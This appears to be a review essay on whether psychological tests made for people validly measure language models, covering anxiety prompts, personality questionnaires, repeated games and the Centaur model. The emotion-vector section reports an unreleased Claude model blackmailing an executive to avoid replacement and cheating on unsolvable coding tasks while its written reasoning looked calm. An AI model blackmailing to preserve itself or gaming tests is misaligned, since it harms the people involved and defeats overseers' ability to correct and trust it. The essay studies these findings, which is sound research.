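The more serious limitation is that Ben-Zion and colleagues measured only questionnaire scores. They present relaxation texts as a possible way to manage a model's biases, but they ran no bias test. The frightening stories were also in the first person, so a model that then rates the statement "I am tense" may simply be answering as the narrator would. A relaxation exercise changes the last thing the narrator went through, so it would lower the score for the same reason.

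### Is "anxiety" the right word?

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) argue that the field relies too heavily on comparisons with people. They found that the share of abstracts in a large archive of language-processing papers with at least one sentence treating a technology as human-like rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. They do not discuss the anxiety study, but several of their arguments apply to it.

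One problem is that tests made for people can miss weaknesses that only language models have. For instance, models do worse on tasks and examples that were rare in their training text, and no anxiety questionnaire would reveal that. Another is that a psychological label narrows the search for remedies. Someone who calls a model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with the user, may try to fix it with prompts about independence and self-assertion. Similarly, researchers who describe the problem as anxiety turn to relaxation exercises, although the October 2024 results suggest that simply removing the preprompt would help.

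Ibrahim and Cheng also warn against treating behavior in one context as a trait of the model. They prefer to describe such behavior as role-play, in which the model produces what a certain character would say. They accept that human comparisons have been useful, but want researchers to use other approaches as well.

Ben-Zion and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They write that they use "anxiety" metaphorically, for GPT-4's answers on scales designed for people, and that models clearly do not experience emotions in a human way. This addresses the charge that they attribute feelings to a machine, but they also describe their approach as taking ChatGPT to therapy and conclude that emotional text affects GPT-4 negatively. If anxiety is only a name for a questionnaire score, lowering the score is useful only if it leads to better answers for users.

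Hagendorff and colleagues offer a more ambitious defense, using a distinction borrowed from ethnography. A thin description of a model covers only its internal representations, for example by mapping which parts of the network respond to which inputs. A thick description adds psychological terms. They argue that these terms can help explain behavior even if nothing inside the network directly corresponds to them, as they do for people, whose mental states do not match specific sets of brain cells one to one. They acknowledge that the terms can also give the public false expectations of what machines can do.

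The defense is sound as a general principle. Psychologists could explain behavior by memory or fear long before anyone could look for either in the brain. The thick description is legitimate here, but so far it explains little. A psychological term should predict something beyond the observations that led researchers to use it. Calling people "anxious" helps predict what they will avoid and how well they will sleep. In the models, it predicts only that a text which raises anxiety scores will also slightly raise the number of biased answers, and this held in only four of six models. Describing the models as "distracted by earlier text" would have predicted the larger effect, which anxious and neutral preprompts shared.

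### Emotion concepts inside a model

In the first version, Coda-Forno and colleagues wrote that the precise mechanism linking these states to behavior was unknown. Three years later, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a mechanism inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions and recorded the network's activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the resulting pattern an emotion vector.

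The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a dose of Tylenol, the vector for "afraid" became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, though little else in the prompt changed.

The researchers then tested whether a vector influenced behavior by adding or subtracting it while the model was working, a technique called steering. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Modest steering toward "desperate" raised this to 72%, and equally modest steering toward "calm" lowered it to zero. In programming tasks that had no honest solution, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering toward it.

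This is much better evidence than a questionnaire that something like an emotion affects what a model does. It also suggests how a preprompt could influence an unrelated question. The researchers wrote two versions of a message about a marriage. One said things had been "really hard" and the other "really good," and both continued with the same sentence about an anniversary party. In the later layers of the network, the "happy" vector still differed between the two versions while the model processed the identical words, and it differed strongly just before the reply.

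But it does not supply the mechanism behind the anxiety study. The main experiments include no test of social bias, and they cover only one model, which did not exist when Coda-Forno and his colleagues ran their study. The results also contradict the idea that negative emotions make behavior worse. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, apparently because it made the model less hesitant, and steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced it. Emotions also would not easily explain why neutral preprompts increased biased answers as much as anxious ones did.

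Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors were "locally scoped," meaning that they tracked whichever emotion mattered for the next stretch of text, whether it belonged to the user, the assistant or a fictional character. They found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant. These findings fit the suspicion that GPT-4 answered the anxiety questionnaire as the narrator of the traumatic story, but experiments on a different model can't confirm it.

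Anthropic's own summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), argues that avoiding human comparisons altogether has drawbacks too, because "desperate" now refers to a measurable pattern of activity with known effects on behavior. This is a stronger defense than thick description because researchers can turn the pattern up or down and see whether the predicted behavior follows. It covers only the emotions they tested this way, which do not yet include anxiety as measured by a questionnaire.

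Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors during training and deployment for early warning of misbehavior. The Luo Lab at Stanford likewise concluded from these experiments that a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention could be useful for language models, much as Coda-Forno and colleagues had proposed in 2023. Such monitoring would probably have to measure the network's internal activity, because when the researchers steered the model toward "desperate," it sometimes cheated on the programming tasks while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

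## Whether tests made for people measure the same thing in models

A mathematics exam written for undergraduates separates stronger students from weaker ones. Sixth-graders' scores on it would vary too, but perhaps for other reasons. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the exam might measure how well sixth-graders can look up answers on a phone without being caught.

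The exam lacks measurement invariance. A test is invariant if two people with the same amount of the property being tested have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where X is the score, ξ the true amount of the property, g the group and F the distribution of scores. A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. Without invariance, a test may have good construct validity among people and none among language models.

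A simple equation for one questionnaire item shows how this could happen:

answer = α + λξ + ε

Here α is a baseline, λ (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on the property, and ε is noise. Suppose people's answers to "I am outgoing," on a five-point scale, start at 3 and rise by 0.8 for each standard deviation of extraversion. An answer of 4 then suggests a fairly extraverted person. But if training had taught models to give sociable answers, their baseline might be 4 and their loading zero. Every model would then answer about 4, regardless of how outgoing its behavior was.

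### Seven requirements and 25 studies

In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) adapted professional standards for testing people into seven requirements for testing language models. They checked 25 studies published between June 2022 and September 2023 against these requirements. None gave evidence of meeting all seven, even though any evidence at all earned the top mark.

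The sample includes the first version of Coda-Forno's anxiety study, which did better than most.

| Requirement | What it asks for | The anxiety study |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Stable scores across repeated runs and equivalent versions | Found evidence by reordering the answer options |
| Validity | Theory and evidence that support the interpretation of the score | Linked scores to other tasks, which nobody had validated for models |
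| Suitability | A format the model can handle | Used a written questionnaire |
| Non-disclosure | No test material in the training data | Reworded the items and compared the answers |
| Validity for all models | Separate evidence for each model in a comparison | Not applicable, since it tested one model |
| Valid translations | Evidence for each language version | Not applicable |
| Transparency | A procedure that others can repeat | Used a proprietary model that may not remain available |

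In the sample, only Coda-Forno and his colleagues got evidence of reliability from changing the order of the options. They were also the only ones to show that reworded items still worked like the originals, though the lenient grading helped them because the answers to the two wordings agreed only loosely.

The sample also includes Binz and Schulz's study of GPT-3. Löhn and colleagues credit it with discussing validity and contamination, but not with acting on either. Their verdict on contamination seems harsh, since Binz and Schulz switched to procedurally generated tasks because of it.

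CogBench came out after the audit stopped collecting papers. It would do well on non-disclosure, because a program generates most of its tasks, but two of its design choices go against the audit's advice. It runs models at temperature zero, which Löhn and colleagues say can guarantee perfect agreement between repeated runs while covering only a small part of a model's behavior. It also scales every metric to the average person, and the audit advises against comparing people with models until it is clear that a test measures the same construct in both.

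### Is it an ontological error?

Sühr and colleagues go further and call it an ontological error to treat models' scores on human tests as strong evidence of human-like traits. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Sühr and colleagues start with how psychologists build a personality test. Psychologists write items for a particular population, collect answers from a sample of it, keep the items whose loadings fit the theory, and then check that the scores predict behavior. No language model belonged to that population, so nobody can assume that the loadings carry over to models. The trait may not carry over either. Psychologists define human personality by how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving, and Sühr and colleagues mention anxiety as a trait that may be meaningless for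 models.

Their most convincing example is the Big Five, the five broad traits that many personality tests measure. On one such test, scored from 1 to 5, human averages range from 2.89 for negative emotionality to 3.66 for agreeableness. Random answers would average 3, and so would giving the same answer every time, because half the statements are scored in reverse. For example, strongly agreeing with both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet" earns a 5 and a 1. A model can therefore score close to the average person without having anything like a personality.

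This shows that a human-like average is poor evidence of a human-like trait, but it doesn't show that the trait is absent. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove models lack personality. Researchers can only check whether the theory behind a test explains models' answers as well as it explains people's. The mistake is therefore an unsupported inference, which evidence could correct, and they allow for recalibrating human tests for models. But the check needs a representative sample of models, and they concede that nobody knows what one would look like. A single leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many built from the same few.

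Researchers may be able to make progress without first settling what models are. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, favors an account on which a construct gets its meaning from its lawful relations to other constructs and to observations. On this view, researchers could justify the term "risk-taking" by showing that a model's score predicts its other risky choices, without deciding whether the model has a taste for risk as a person does.

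CogBench is less open to the charge of ontological error than a personality questionnaire is. Its scale separates random play from human play, and some of its metrics describe choices without assuming a hidden trait. If a model's estimates barely move when it sees the color of the ball, it gives little weight to that evidence, regardless of its internal workings. But a metric's name can imply behavior that the task didn't test. "Risk-taking," for example, suggests that the model would also take risks outside the balloon task.

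### Do self-reports predict behavior?

Several recent studies directly tested the link between scores and behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and self-regulation. Training models to follow instructions reduced the variability of their answers by 40% on the Big Five and 45% on self-regulation.

The researchers then ran 12 instruction-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. Others measured stereotyping, how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction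 that research on people would predict, which is close to chance. Qwen3 235B, an open model, did better than chance at 82%, so the mismatch with research on people may not hold for every large model.

Han and colleagues also told models to adopt an agreeable persona. The models' self-rated agreeableness rose sharply (β = 3.95), but their tendency to give in to the user hardly changed (β = 0.03, p = .67).

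The study doesn't show whether the questionnaire or the card game is flawed. The card game is also a test made for people, much like CogBench's balloon task. If it doesn't capture how models handle risk in practice, we learn little about the questionnaire from a mismatch between the two. Löhn and colleagues had raised the same problem about the anxiety study.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem by comparing models' questionnaire answers with their behavior in tasks closer to ordinary use. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. They also had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighborhoods to Black and white users, and advise people facing moral dilemmas.

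Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers reworded the items, but many changed their answers when the options appeared in reverse order. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. But scores on different questionnaires were related much as they are in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a rank correlation of 0.47).

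However, the scores had at best a weak positive correlation with behavior, and for sexism and racism the correlation was negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but wrote letters for women full of words about warmth and community, a stereotype that can hurt applicants. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or Black people may trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not.

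The negative correlations need some caution because the behavioral comparison covers only 16 models. With so few, a rank correlation must reach about 0.5 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance. The data therefore give little reason to trust the questionnaires, but they don't show that a better score generally means worse behavior. The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism.

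In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested whether Big Five scores can distinguish one model from another. They gave one questionnaire to a much larger sample of 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits also effectively formed a single trait, with correlations of at least 0.92, and training shifted scores toward socially desirable answers. This is close to the imaginary case in which all models learn to give the sociable answer to "I am outgoing."

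### What reaches CogBench

These findings mostly concern questionnaires, which Coda-Forno's colleagues also distrust. CogBench scores models on their choices, so it avoids the problem of models describing themselves one way and behaving differently. Its metrics also vary a great deal between models, unlike the Big Five scores. But some of that variation could come from the prompts. Researchers could check by running each task with several wordings and calculating, as Zierahn and colleagues did, how much of the variance lies between models.

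The results bear more directly on CogBench's external validity, which is how well a test result predicts behavior outside the test. In the preprint, Coda-Forno and colleagues concede that external validity "is yet to be shown for LLMs." This matters because readers may predict a model's behavior from the names of the metrics. One could test the exploration metric by ranking models on the horizon task, then checking whether those that explored more also try more possible causes of a bug when working as software agents.

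Hagendorff and colleagues' methodological reply is to run controlled, hypothesis-driven experiments. Good controls can show that a model explored on purpose in the horizon task, but showing that it will explore anywhere else requires a second set of observations.

The reply also draws on an old distinction in psychology between competence, what a subject is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*, warn that critics may overlook an incidental obstacle that keeps a capable model from succeeding, or dismiss a successful strategy because it isn't the human one. Both warnings are fair, but researchers can also use the distinction to explain away every failed test of a hypothesis they favor, so they need separate evidence that the competence exists.

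### Games with known payoffs

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz et al., 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, provides such evidence. Coda-Forno is its third author, after Elif Akata and Lion Schulz, and Eric Schulz is the last. Five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, played 1,224 ten-round games against one another. In each round, both players chose between two options, and a payoff table determined how many points each received. GPT-4 did best, earning 85% of the points possible under ideal conditions.

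Akata and colleagues then looked closely at two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 8 points if they cooperate and 5 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. When GPT-4's partner defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated again. The researchers call this "unforgiving," but it also scored higher, since defecting in the nine remaining rounds earns 90 points and cooperating earns 72.

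The other game is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. If they match, the player who prefers that activity gets 10 points and the other gets 7; otherwise, neither gets any. People often take turns. When GPT-4 played a partner that alternated, it kept choosing its own favorite, so the two matched only half the time. That strategy earns 50 points over ten rounds, while taking turns would earn 85.

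GPT-4 had detected the pattern. When asked to predict its partner's next move, it was correct from the fifth round on, or from the third when it only observed the game. This is a clear case of competence without performance, so the researchers tried asking GPT-4 to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, and it coordinated better.

They also varied the order and labels of the options, the currency, the cover story and the length of the game. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option in every variation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two of the main prompt variations, both of which paid in coins. A different framing can matter more. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024) describes GPT-4 cooperating in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma between friends, with the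 explanation that it would have no later chance to repair the friendship. In the repeated game, GPT-4 began cooperating again once Akata and colleagues mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

The known payoffs make these results easier to interpret than a questionnaire score. Anyone can verify that GPT-4 gave up points in the Battle of the Sexes without assuming that it has a human trait. Calling it selfish in general would again require evidence from outside the game. The study provides a little, because asking GPT-4 to predict the other player's move first improved coordination with human players as well as with a scripted partner, though only within the same kind of game.

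### Centaur, a model of people

Coda-Forno and many others also co-wrote *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the 2025 *Nature* paper that introduced Centaur. Centaur is a language model meant to predict people's behavior, which is a different purpose from CogBench's. The team trained Llama 3.1 70B further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. For participants left out of the training data, Centaur predicted choices better than existing cognitive models did, including in some experiments with new cover stories or altered rules.

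Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested it on 30 short moral scenarios. They changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed a lot. For instance, someone who set traps for stray cats now set them for rats. They had 374 people rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

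Centaur's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original versions and 0.61 on the reworded ones. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points between versions, and Centaur's by 1.25. Centaur underreacted to a change in wording that should have made a difference, which is the reverse of prompt sensitivity. The original Llama model did about as well (0.64), so the extra training on human choices brought no visible benefit here.

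The fall from 0.99 to 0.61 exaggerates the problem somewhat. People judged every original scenario clearly good or clearly bad, with no average ratings between −1.9 and 2.4. Based on the published averages, a rule that gave all the good deeds one score and all the bad deeds another would also correlate with people's ratings at 0.99. The reworded scenarios, some of them bizarre, required finer judgments. Centaur's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.83 and people's at 0.54, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, a correlation of 0.61 is too low for Centaur to replace human participants in a new study of this kind without a check against real people.

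The Centaur team does not appear to have published a reply to this test. Other critics question what the model explains. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) calls Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition and notes that the team had toned down its claim to a unified model of cognition by publication. *Centaur: A model without a theory* welcomes the collection of experiments as a resource but disputes the model's contribution to theory.

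None of this refutes CogBench, where a difference between GPT-4 and people is a finding about GPT-4, not a prediction error as it would be for Centaur. But both projects depend on results carrying over to new situations, and Schröder and colleagues show that a near-perfect match on familiar items can hide a much weaker one on new items.

### From test scores to deployment

For AI safety, external validity matters most when a developer decides whether to release a model, because a test score can support that decision only if it predicts how the model will behave in use. A company that relied on the sexism questionnaire would have wrongly approved Gemini 2.5 Flash to write reference letters. A worrying score that predicts nothing could also keep a harmless model off the market.

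Sühr and colleagues give the example of the bar exam, where models' results attracted wide attention. A judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had invented. Passing the exam is reasonable evidence that a person is fit to practice, partly because people who know the law rarely make up precedents, but a model that passes may still make them up.

To use the balloon task to decide whether a model could manage a purchasing budget, a developer would first have to run a range of models on both the task and a realistic simulation of purchasing, then confirm on further models that balloon scores predict simulation results. The developer would also have to repeat the check as models changed, since measurement invariance can fail between two language models as well as between models and people, as Sühr and colleagues argue. Where a realistic simulation exists, the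 developer should give its results more weight than the balloon score. A validated psychological test would be most useful for the many situations that nobody has had time to simulate.
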